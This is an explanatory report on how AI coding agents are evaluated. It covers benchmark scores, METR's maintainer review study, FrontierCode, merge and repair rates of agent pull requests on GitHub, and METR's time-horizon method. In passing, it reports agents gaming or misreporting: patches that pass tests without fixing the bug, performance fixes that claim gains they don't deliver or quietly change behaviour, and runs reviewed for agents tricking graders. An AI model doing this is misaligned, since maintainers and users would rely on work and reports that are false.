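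Small differences in score mean very little. Half a point, or two or three tasks, separates Claude Mythos 5 from Claude Fable 5 on Verified. The software around the model can affect the score far more. Brand and Denain got 33% from DeepSeek's R1 model with their own tools, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with different ones. In September 2026, the AI company Morph listed a developer-reported score of 89.9% on SWE-Bench Pro for Claude Opus 5.5, while the best result on Scale AI's standardized public ranking was 61.5%, from Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The gap doesn't measure the effect of the set-up, since the models also differ, but the two scores don't belong in one ranking.

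One remedy is to write tasks specifically for testing AI. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) had working engineers write 100 change requests for projects in 11 languages, each with its own grader. Before using a task, the team confirmed that the reference solution got full marks and that unchanged code got none. For nearly half the tasks, they also tested the grader on alternative solutions, lazy solutions and deliberate attempts to fool it, and checked that it marked them correctly. They keep 76 of the tasks private so that companies can't train on them.

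Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3%, and on 80 of the 100 tasks no model got full marks in all five of its attempts. These figures show that the best models still make many mistakes when the tasks are new and the graders have had some testing. They don't mean that agents fail a third of ordinary programming work, because the makers chose tasks that would be difficult for current models and gave partial credit.

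Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that no benchmark, old or new, should have a leaderboard without an audit trail. Whoever publishes a score would also have to publish the problems reviewers found in the tasks, the unstated details the tests require, the steps taken to prevent leaks, and a second score on the cleanest tasks. The rule would cover companies' private benchmarks, whose results outsiders currently have to take on trust. It would have helped with SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI announced that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken but did not publish its verdict on each one, so nobody else can recalculate the scores with the broken tasks removed. But an audit trail can't make the tests cover everything maintainers care about. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject many patches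 that pass.

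## Would maintainers merge code that passes the tests?

Showing passing patches to maintainers is the direct way to find out how many are good enough to merge.

For a March 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Together they reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The pull requests came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newest model dates from September 2025.

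### How the review worked

METR took the agents' patches from Epoch AI's benchmark runs and uploaded them to private copies of the projects, restored to their state at the time of each issue. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31 had failed and served as a side check. METR also mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had merged.

The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They may have guessed some by remembering an old fix or recognizing patterns typical of AI-written code. For each patch, they either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

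The maintainers were supposed to review as they do in real life, with two exceptions. CI would not run on such old versions of the code, so they had to trust a report that the patches had passed a set of tests. They also had to overlook missing tests, because nobody had properly instructed the agents to write any. The second exception helps the agents, because a fix to the calendar library without the Berlin test would normally have gone back to its author.

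### Why 34% counts as 50%

The study included human fixes to measure how strict the reviewers were. The projects had merged every one of them, yet the four maintainers accepted only about 68%. Most of the rejected fixes were close to mergeable. On average, the maintainers rated the human fixes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way there. Reviewers disagree about final details, and a project's standards can change over the years.

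The maintainers accept only 68% of good human fixes, so it would be unfair to expect them to accept 100% of an agent's. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a 34% merge rate gets 0.34 ÷ 0.68, or 50%. The test scores don't need this correction because all the human fixes pass the tests.

METR's counts imply that the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues and that the maintainers would have merged their patches on about 21%, a raw gap of 35 percentage points. Dividing 21% by 0.68 to allow for strict reviewers gives about 31%, which reduces the gap to the 24 points that METR reports as its main result. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

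The division is correct if the reviewers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accept some bad ones, the adjusted figure overstates the agents' performance. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 55% and 81%, which would make the adjusted gap between about 18 and 30 points. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty, so the 24 points is a rough figure.

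METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. That can't be entirely right, because OpenAI's audit a month earlier had found tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests reject correct solutions. As a check, the maintainers reviewed the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample is small, but even if the maintainers had accepted one failing patch in ten, the raw merge rate would have risen by only about four points.

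The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so it is impossible to tell whether the project has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

METR also converted the results into time horizons, meaning the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both figures are uncertain because most tasks in the benchmark are short and similar in length, but METR considers the large difference between them reliable.

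### What was wrong with the rejected patches

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch that had passed the tests. Some patches did not really solve the problem, some solved it but broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 hardly raised the merge rate, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now had no problem worse than poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

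When an agent works unsupervised, a patch that passes the tests without fixing the bug is more dangerous than untidy code, because nobody will notice the problem unless a person reads the patch or a user complains. Untidy code can usually be cleaned up later, and a project that cares less about tidiness might merge it as it is.

In August 2025, METR published a pilot that looked more closely at what working patches lack. It used 18 tasks from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The human solutions changed over 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later March sample.

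An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then examined one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and this is what the staff found wrong with those four:

| Problem | Passing patches that had it |
|---|---|
| Too few tests of its own | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 3 of 4 |
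| Errors in formatting, style checks or types | 3 of 4 |
| Wordy, fragile or hard-to-maintain code | 2 of 4 |
| Main function still not right | 1 of 4 |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of these four mergeable, about a third of the time the developers took to do a whole task. The 26-minute average is based on rough guesses by people who don't maintain the projects.

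One of the four was a function for splitting text by visible characters, so that a family emoji counts as one character even though a computer stores it as several. The agent's version passed all the tests. But it used its own counting code when the library already had a function for that, and it added checks the project didn't need. Its own tests and documentation also fell short. METR estimated that the repair would take 15 minutes. The calendar library's maintainer had the same complaint about the new helper function.

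The pilot's result of none out of 15 isn't directly comparable with the much better March result because the standards were different. The pilot's patches needed their own tests and documentation, while the maintainers in March ignored missing tests. The pilot also had no human patches for comparison. Real maintainers later rejected about a third of the human fixes they saw, so METR's staff might have rejected some human work too.

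### Did merge rates improve at all in 2025?

If maintainers' verdicts improve more slowly than test scores, benchmarks overstate the speed of progress as well as its level. In the March study, the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. METR regards this as weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. In METR's checks, leaving out GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark when it came out, cuts the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores, though that result is also noisy.

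Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a bolder conclusion from the same data, that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. Its author compared three descriptions of the merge rates: a steady rise, a single step up around the end of 2024, and no change. He or she left out one data point, fitted each description to the rest, and measured how badly it predicted the missing one. "No change" had the lowest squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the steady rise.

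The numbers can't support that. Their square roots give the typical error, which is about 10 percentage points for "no change" and about 11 for the steady rise. A one-point difference across five models is very weak evidence. The simplest description also has an advantage with so few data points, because there is less in it to get wrong. It even beat the step up that the author could see in the chart.

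A merge rate is also a coarse measure of programming ability. When Claude Opus 4 turned failing patches into working but untidy ones, the code improved but the merge rate barely moved. A narrower version of the argument still holds. METR's data show no clear rise in merge rates after early 2025, although people talked throughout that year about how quickly coding models were improving. Entropic Thoughts adds in a postscript that newer models may well have taken another step, but that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully.

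### FrontierCode: writing the maintainer's judgment down

Having maintainers read every patch is slow and expensive, and it would have to be repeated for each new model. In June 2026, Cognition released FrontierCode, a benchmark meant to record maintainers' judgment once, so that a computer can apply it to any number of patches. More than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks for it from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan et al., 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

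The agent gets a short request, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, along with the project's general rules on testing, formatting and style. The grading then covers much of what a reviewer would look at:

| What a reviewer wants to know | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Hidden tests |
| Does it break anything or violate formatting rules? | The project's own build, test and style commands |
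| Do the agent's tests detect the problem? | They must fail on the old code |
| Does it leave unrelated code alone? | Limits on which files change and by how much |
| Is the code well written? | A language model compares it with the maintainer's written criteria |

On open-ended tasks, a language model can also adapt the hidden tests to the names the agent chose. This should prevent unfair failures like the Pylint one, where agents had to guess a function's name. The task writers tried to fool their own graders with lazy or deliberately wrong solutions, then wrote unusual but valid ones to make sure those passed.

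Each criterion is either a "blocker", which a patch must meet for the maintainer to accept it, or a "non-blocker", which affects quality but would not necessarily stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets.

Suppose the calendar bug were a FrontierCode task. The blockers might require that lists and reminders both show the right time, that the fix uses no outside package, and that the agent's tests fail on the old code. Clear names might be a non-blocker. An agent tries five times. Three of its patches fail a blocker and score zero, and the other two meet 90% and 70% of the weighted criteria. The agent passes 40% of the time, but its average score is 32%. A FrontierCode score is therefore normally lower than the share of patches that a maintainer would merge, since even a mergeable patch can lose points.

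Whether a patch is judged mergeable depends heavily on which problems the maintainers choose as blockers. In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function called `LOG_WARNING`. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING` writes, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero. Another maintainer might have merged it despite the flaw, or fixed the lines personally.

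Lu and colleagues reported scores for Opus 4.8, the best model at launch, and Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model. The scores cover three sets of tasks, each contained in the next.

| Set | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond (the 50 hardest tasks) | 13.4% | 3.8% |
| Main (the 100 hardest) | 34.3% | 16% |
| Extended (all 150) | 51.8% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. Diamond is the hardest third of a difficult benchmark, so low scores are to be expected, and they don't show how well agents handle ordinary pull requests.

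Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the first revision reports only the Main and Extended sets and gives zero to any run in which the agent looked up the solution online. Version 2.0, from October 27, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that the agent could work out from the request and the code. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and a neighboring function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. In the calendar library, the agent would have to notice the reminders.

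| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The top two models lost about ten points on the new version, and the other four lost between 19 and 27. Models that had looked nearly equal were far apart once the tasks were larger and less fully specified. The table can't show how much models improved after June, because the tasks and criteria also changed. It also predates Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on November 9 according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

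### Can a company that sells coding agents grade them?

Cognition sells Devin and, according to its *Research* page, trains its own coding models, which gives it a stake in how the models rank. It also keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't audit them as they audited SWE-bench.

The published results don't look rigged in Cognition's favor. SWE-2, judging by its name the successor to the company's own SWE-1.6, fell from third to fifth among the six models in the table when version 2.0 of the benchmark replaced version 1.1. The accuracy claims are harder to assess, because Lu and colleagues say in one place that FrontierCode has 81% fewer false positives (bad patches that pass) than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it has 81% fewer misclassifications of any kind, which would also include good patches that fail.

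A bigger weakness is that FrontierCode's launch results include no score for human contributors. Merged human fixes scored 68% with METR's reviewers, and without that baseline METR's results would have looked much worse for AI. FrontierCode may need a similar correction. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition says its checks often found subtle faults in the merged code, including a security hole that it reported to the project's maintainers. If the graders catch such faults, some merged changes would score zero. The benchmark would then be measuring whether code is as good as a maintainer would like after 40 hours of thought, a higher standard than most pull requests have to meet.

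### How much would instructions and feedback help?

METR's agents had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, as the developer who wrote the calendar fix did. METR therefore does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review. It thinks better prompting and tools could probably solve many of the remaining problems with code quality and project standards.

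The evidence on whether instructions help is mixed. In the pilot, the prompt told the agent to run the project's style checks, and three of the four working patches still had errors in formatting, style or types. But the model was from early 2025 and had basic tools, and METR had spent only a few hours on the prompt. FrontierCode gives every agent the project's written rules, and the best model at launch still missed almost half the available points on the full set. Some missing requirements are hard to anticipate. The maintainer in the `LOG_WARNING` task could have written a rule about multi-line warnings, but few people would think of it before seeing a patch that got it wrong.

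Feedback would probably help more. One comment from a reviewer would be enough to fix the `LOG_WARNING` patch or a missing page of documentation. If the question is what agents can do, METR's caution is right, and the 24-point gap exaggerates their weakness. But someone has to read a patch before commenting on it, so a maintainer who hoped to merge the agent's work without looking would still have to supervise it.

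A second AI model could do some of this reviewing. FrontierCode already relies on a language model to judge code quality, and METR suggested in 2025 that if such judges prove reliable, companies could use them to train agents on the qualities that tests miss. That training would make the gap less likely to last. It is hard to know how far to trust the judges until someone compares their ratings with those of maintainers on the same patches.

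METR proposes a follow-up that would let work continue through review and revision, then compare how long agents and people take to finish a patch. To be useful to maintainers, the comparison would also have to count the time they spend reviewing.

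## What happens to agents' pull requests in real projects?

The maintainers in METR's study judged patches in private copies of their projects, where nobody would use the result. Agents also open thousands of pull requests a day in live projects on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code. GitHub's public records show which pull requests the projects merged, and often what reviewers said and what needed fixing afterwards.

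The simplest summary of these records is the merge rate, the share of proposed changes that maintainers accept. It depends partly on code quality, but also on which tasks people give to agents and who is allowed to merge the results.

### How researchers find agents' work

Most studies use a dataset called AIDev. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced the first version, which was built by searching GitHub for traces that five agents leave in their pull requests. The larger version described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) has 932,791 pull requests and ends on August 1, 2025. Researchers usually work with a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity).

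*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that the agents get their work in different ways. The table also gives the trace that Li and colleagues searched for in the first version. A branch is a separate copy of the code where someone prepares a change.

| Agent | How it gets a job | Trace | Pull requests in the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | A developer runs it | Branch name starts with "codex/" | 21,799 |
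| GitHub Copilot | A maintainer assigns it an issue | Branch name starts with "copilot/", plus account name | 4,970 |
| Devin | Through chat or a web page | Devin's own account | 4,827 |
| Cursor | A developer runs it | Branch name starts with "cursor/" | 1,541 |
| Claude Code | A developer runs it | A line crediting Claude as co-author | 459 |

If a developer deletes the line crediting Claude, the pull request looks like human work, which makes any comparison between agents and people less accurate. Studies that use the AIDev dataset also share many of the same pull requests, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between studies of separate data.

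The subset runs from December 24, 2024 to July 30, 2025. Codex only came out in May 2025, so nearly two-thirds of the data comes from its first eleven weeks. Agents have improved a lot since then, and people now use different ones. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese et al., 2026) covers 18,375 merged pull requests that agents helped write in Java projects. Claude Code worked on 29% of them, compared with about 1% of AIDev's subset. The Java projects are mostly small, so the two samples aren't directly comparable, but the shift is large.

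### Documentation is easier to get merged than a bug fix

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 33,596 pull requests in the subset. Projects had merged 71.5% of them, but that average mostly reflects Codex. The merge rate for the other four agents together was about 51%.

| Agent | All tasks | Documentation | Bug fixes | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
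| Codex | 82.6% | 92% | 82% | 68% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 75% | 57% | Only 3 attempts |
| Devin | 53.8% | 71% | 43% | 35% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 61% | 42% | 27% |

Every agent had a higher merge rate for documentation than for bug fixes. This makes sense because a reviewer can check documentation by reading it, and bad writing in it won't crash a program. Performance changes, which are meant to make software faster or use fewer resources, had the lowest merge rate, at 55% overall. A company could therefore raise its agent's merge rate just by giving it more documentation to write.

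Developers seem to give agents a different mix of jobs than they keep for themselves. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 567 Claude Code pull requests from February to April 2025 with 567 that the same developers had made in the same projects without it. Among the merged pull requests that the researchers classified, 18.8% of Claude Code's involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the developers' own. Refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does, was also more common in Claude Code's pull requests (24.9% against 14.9%).

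In Watanabe and colleagues' comparison, maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. This seven-point gap is much smaller than in the first version of Li and colleagues' AIDev dataset, where projects with at least 500 stars had merged 52.5% of Claude Code's pull requests and 76.8% of people's by June 22, 2025. The earlier dataset had only 101 pull requests from Claude Code, and its rates count those still open as unmerged. Watanabe and colleagues' comparison is also fairer because both groups of pull requests carry a trusted contributor's name.

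### Who has the right to merge?

A pull request from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code usually comes from the account of the developer who ran the agent, and that developer may also be able to merge it. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) studied 1,262 performance fixes from a newer version of the AIDev dataset, which runs to October 24, 2025 and adds a sixth agent, Google's Jules. Of the fixes that were merged, the person who ran the agent merged 81% of Codex's, 95% of Cursor's and 84% of Claude Code's. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, so someone else has to accept them.

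This probably explains part of Codex's lead over Copilot. A developer who runs an agent can also throw away a bad attempt before opening a pull request, so the merge rate doesn't count it.

Merge rates for people have a similar problem. Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 agent pull requests, almost all from Devin, with 953 human ones in five projects in the first half of 2025. The projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the people's, but many of the people had merged their own changes without anyone's approval. Someone other than the author merged 39% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the people's. Permissions don't explain the whole gap, however, since reviewers approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's.

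Merge rates also vary with a project's record of accepting agents' work. Projects that had merged no more than 40% of their earlier agent pull requests merged 33% of the performance fixes in the study, while those that had merged over 90% merged 84%. Some maintainers may dislike agents, or some projects may be getting better work out of them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

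### Why projects close a fix without merging it

In early 2025, Devin proposed deleting two lines from crewAI, a toolkit for building agents, because they put the same results into a model's instructions twice. A maintainer's account posted an AI-written review, but nobody approved the change, and eight days later Devin closed its own pull request for inactivity. Four weeks after that, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change in seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. Devin's pull request would count as a failure in a merge rate, even though the project later accepted the same deletion.

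Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, examined the 8,106 attempted bug fixes in AIDev's subset, which come from all five agents. Projects had merged 65.0%, closed 26.1% without merging, and left 8.9% open. Excluding the open pull requests raises the overall merge rate to 71%, and Copilot's from 42% to 54%.

Two of the researchers then read a random sample of 326 closed fixes, which took about 100 hours, and recorded the main reason for each. Their 12 reasons fall into these groups:

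| Group | Reasons (number of fixes) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technical faults | Failed tests (59), wrong or incomplete fix (50), failed deployment (10), failed build (7) | 39% |
| No longer needed | Another pull request solved the problem (72), issue obsolete or low priority (26) | 30% |
| Review process | Inactivity (30), unfinished review (18), rejection after revisions (16), no review (15), no explanation (13) | 28% |
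| Other | Various (10) | 3% |

A clear technical fault was the main reason in about four cases out of ten. The true figure could be higher, because the 16 fixes that maintainers rejected after the agent had revised them may well have been poor, and when two pull requests fix the same bug, the maintainer may be merging the better one. The reasons also differ by agent. Codex produced 50 of the 59 test failures. Devin had 27 of the 30 closures for inactivity, which fits its practice of closing its own pull requests after a week of inactivity.

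Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues got a similar result in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which examined 353 rejected pull requests of all kinds from the same five agents and the same period. They judged 35.7% to be clear failures by the agent and 31.2% to be matters of workflow, such as duplicates. They could find no reason for the remaining 33.1%. The agents were therefore at fault in 36% to 69% of the rejections, depending on how many of the unexplained ones were bad patches.

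Other researchers had even less information about why pull requests were rejected. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) could not determine the reason for 67.9% of its sample. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 rejected pull requests and found that 38% had received no meaningful response from a person. METR's maintainers had to give a reason for every rejection, but volunteers on a busy project often don't give one.

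### Who edited the change before the merge?

A merged pull request can also contain a good deal of human work. Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 merged pull requests and found that reviewers had stepped in on 56 (15.4%). In half of these, the agent revised its code after feedback, and in the other half a reviewer made the changes. The changes commonly addressed missing tests, CI settings or the project's conventions.

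The 15.4% is probably too low. It includes only one of 167 merged pull requests from Codex, but Codex's work appears on GitHub under the developer's own name, as Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) point out in *Who Finishes the Job?*. If the developer fixes a few lines by hand before merging, nobody else can tell. For the four agents that do sign their work, the paper reports that 54.1% of merged pull requests consisted entirely of signed changes. The rest contained at least one unsigned change, which could have come from a person, an automated tool, or an agent that failed to sign. So people may have edited up to 46% of those pull requests.

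Revision is normal for human work too. Watanabe and colleagues found that 45.1% of the merged Claude Code pull requests had needed changes after they were opened, compared with 41.5% of the developers' own. That difference is small as evidence about code quality, but merge rates can overstate an agent's autonomy because they count a pull request as a success even if somebody else finished the work.

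### How often does merged code need repair?

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also checked whether merged changes needed fixing later. They started with 6,774 merged changes from the five agents, dating from December 2024 to July 2025, in projects with at least 500 stars. For each change, they looked for a bug fix that the project merged within 30 days and that touched at least one of the same files. Of the 4,505 changes with a full 30 days of later history, 22.9% had such a fix.

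But a later fix to the same file doesn't necessarily repair the agent's change. Two of the researchers labeled a sample by hand, and Claude Opus 4.8 then labeled the rest, keeping only the fixes that repaired the agent's change. That left 4.5%. In a later check, a researcher agreed with 90% of the repairs Claude identified.

The comparison with people uses a smaller group, because the human data ends on June 28, 2025. By then, 3.68% of 2,012 agent changes had needed a repair, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human ones. The difference in the raw rates is about one extra repair for every 75 merges. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The result comes almost entirely from Codex and Devin, because the early cut-off left very little data on the other three agents.

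Both rates are minimums because they leave out repairs that took longer than 30 days or changed different files, as well as bugs nobody has noticed.

The same agent wrote 69.6% of the repairs to agents' changes, and people wrote 27.4%. "The same agent" only means that, for example, one Codex pull request fixed an earlier one. The figures are encouraging if the worry is that agents leave their mistakes for others to fix, but they don't show who found the bug or asked for the repair. After the calendar fix broke another developer's app, for example, an agent could have written the next patch, but only once somebody had noticed the complaint.

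Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found a more favorable result for Codex. The study counted reverts, which undo an earlier change, within 90 days of a merge. The revert rate was 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin, and the other three agents did not differ significantly from people. Kraishan suggests that agents may write cautious code, or that people may give them small, well-specified jobs.

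Takerngsaksiri and colleagues provide the better comparison of agents with people, because they compare changes within the same projects and check that each repair concerns the change in question. The human changes in Kraishan's study come from 810 projects, while the Codex figure covers many projects outside that group. Kraishan's search also flagged any revert that touched the file the pull request had changed most, so some of those reverts may have undone something else. Codex had fewer reverts than Devin in Kraishan's study but more verified repairs in the other (5.5% against 3.7%), so neither result is a good basis for choosing between them.

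### Does merged code do what it promises?

Repairs reveal only the faults that somebody noticed. Qi and colleagues describe a Codex change to wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, that was supposed to store the results of some calculations so that zooming in would not repeat them. The library's owner merged the change four minutes after opening it. The new code checks whether it has already processed the audio but never records that it has, so it repeats the calculations every time.

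The researchers tested merged code directly by re-running 30 performance fixes. They built each project as it was before and after the fix, then measured the same operation 12 times per version at three workload sizes. A fix passed if, on the largest workload, it reduced the measured quantity (such as running time) by at least 5%, and the improvement was statistically significant and at least as large as any figure the agent had claimed.

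| Result | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Met the criterion | 18 |
| Improved, but by less than claimed | 3 |
| No significant gain | 6 |
| Made things worse | 3 |

Only ten of the 30 had claimed a specific figure, and four of those reached it. The other 14 successes had claimed no specific figure, so any measurable improvement counted as delivering what they claimed.

The results for these 30 fixes don't establish that 40% of agents' merged performance fixes fail to deliver the intended improvement. The researchers chose fixes that included a change to a test and that they could build and measure easily, which favored small changes whose benefit can easily disappear. All of the fixes date from October 2025 or earlier. The researchers did not re-run any human fixes for comparison, but an older study they cite found that 16% of 98 human optimizations in JavaScript made the code slower in at least one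 JavaScript engine.

More seriously, 14 of the 30 fixes made undisclosed changes to what the software did. In ten of these, the new code crashed or gave a different result on input that the function was meant to handle and that the old code had handled without trouble. One fix to a Java library replaced a slow search with a faster one that could miss an entry if the user had added the entries in descending order. The project had to repair it later.

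The agents' own tests were little help. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they passed there too. That is normal for tests of ordinary behavior, but it means those tests could not show that the software had become faster. The agents' tests also never covered the inputs on which those ten fixes went wrong.

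## How long a task can an AI agent complete?

A merge rate counts a one-line correction and a week's work equally, so it can't show whether agents are managing bigger jobs. METR tries to measure this with its time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. A Google DeepMind engineer quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* called this benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal", but it is also easy to misread.

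### Timing people, then running agents

The method dates from March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automated grader. These five give an idea of the range:

| Task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
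| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Work out conversion rules from examples and write a script that applies them | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

METR then timed experienced professionals doing the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that lacked human times.

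The agents generally get the same instructions and tools as the people. In the 2025 study, each agent tried each task about eight times, and METR now runs each agent six times per task. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task is graded with a score, METR sets the pass mark at roughly the level a person would reach. Staff also review suspicious runs to check whether the agent tricked the grader instead of doing the task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

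### From a success curve to T50 and T80

Agents tend to succeed more often on shorter tasks. METR describes this with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls toward 0% for very long ones. The curve is drawn against the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two is the same size of step as going from ten hours to twenty. Its formula is:

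P = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^b)

P is the chance of success and t is the time a skilled person needs. T50 is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how sharply P falls as tasks get longer. METR fits T50 and b to each agent's record of successes and failures. When t equals T50, the formula becomes 1 / (1 + 1), so P is 50% whatever the value of b.

The other horizons are easier to work out from the odds of success, P / (1 − P), which equal (T50 / t)^b. If an agent has a T50 of 10 hours and b is 1, the odds are 10 hours divided by the length of the task. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so T80 is a quarter of 10 hours, or 2.5 hours. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1, so T99 is 10 hours divided by 99, or about 6 minutes.

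| Time a person needs | Agent's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 95% |
| 2.5 hours | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 20% |

Kwa and colleagues found that T80 was four to six times shorter than T50. Setting b to 1 assumes it is four times shorter, which is the optimistic end of that range. If it is six times shorter, b is about 0.77, and the same agent's 99% horizon drops from 6 minutes to about a minute and a half.

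Both of those 99% figures come from extending the curve into a region with little data. Nobody has measured them, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If two tasks in every hundred were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%.

T80 also needs some care, because METR doesn't measure it separately. T50 and b determine the whole curve. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) pointed out that an agent's T80 can fall because the agent has improved on long tasks. Suppose the agent in the example starts to solve more of the 40-hour tasks and does no worse on anything else. The best-fitting curve becomes flatter, perhaps with a T50 of 12 hours and a b of 0.8, and T80 falls from 2.5 hours to about 2.1. The post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish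 between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

The logistic curve conveniently summarizes the results but doesn't explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and also tried the curve that would result if an agent were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons, so it is hard to tell from data like these which curve is right.

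### Can you leave an agent with a ten-hour horizon alone for ten hours?

The hours in a T50 time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. People often misread T50 as the length of time an agent can work by itself, and this misreading is the first item in METR's list of frequently asked questions. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon might finish in an afternoon a task that takes a person ten hours.

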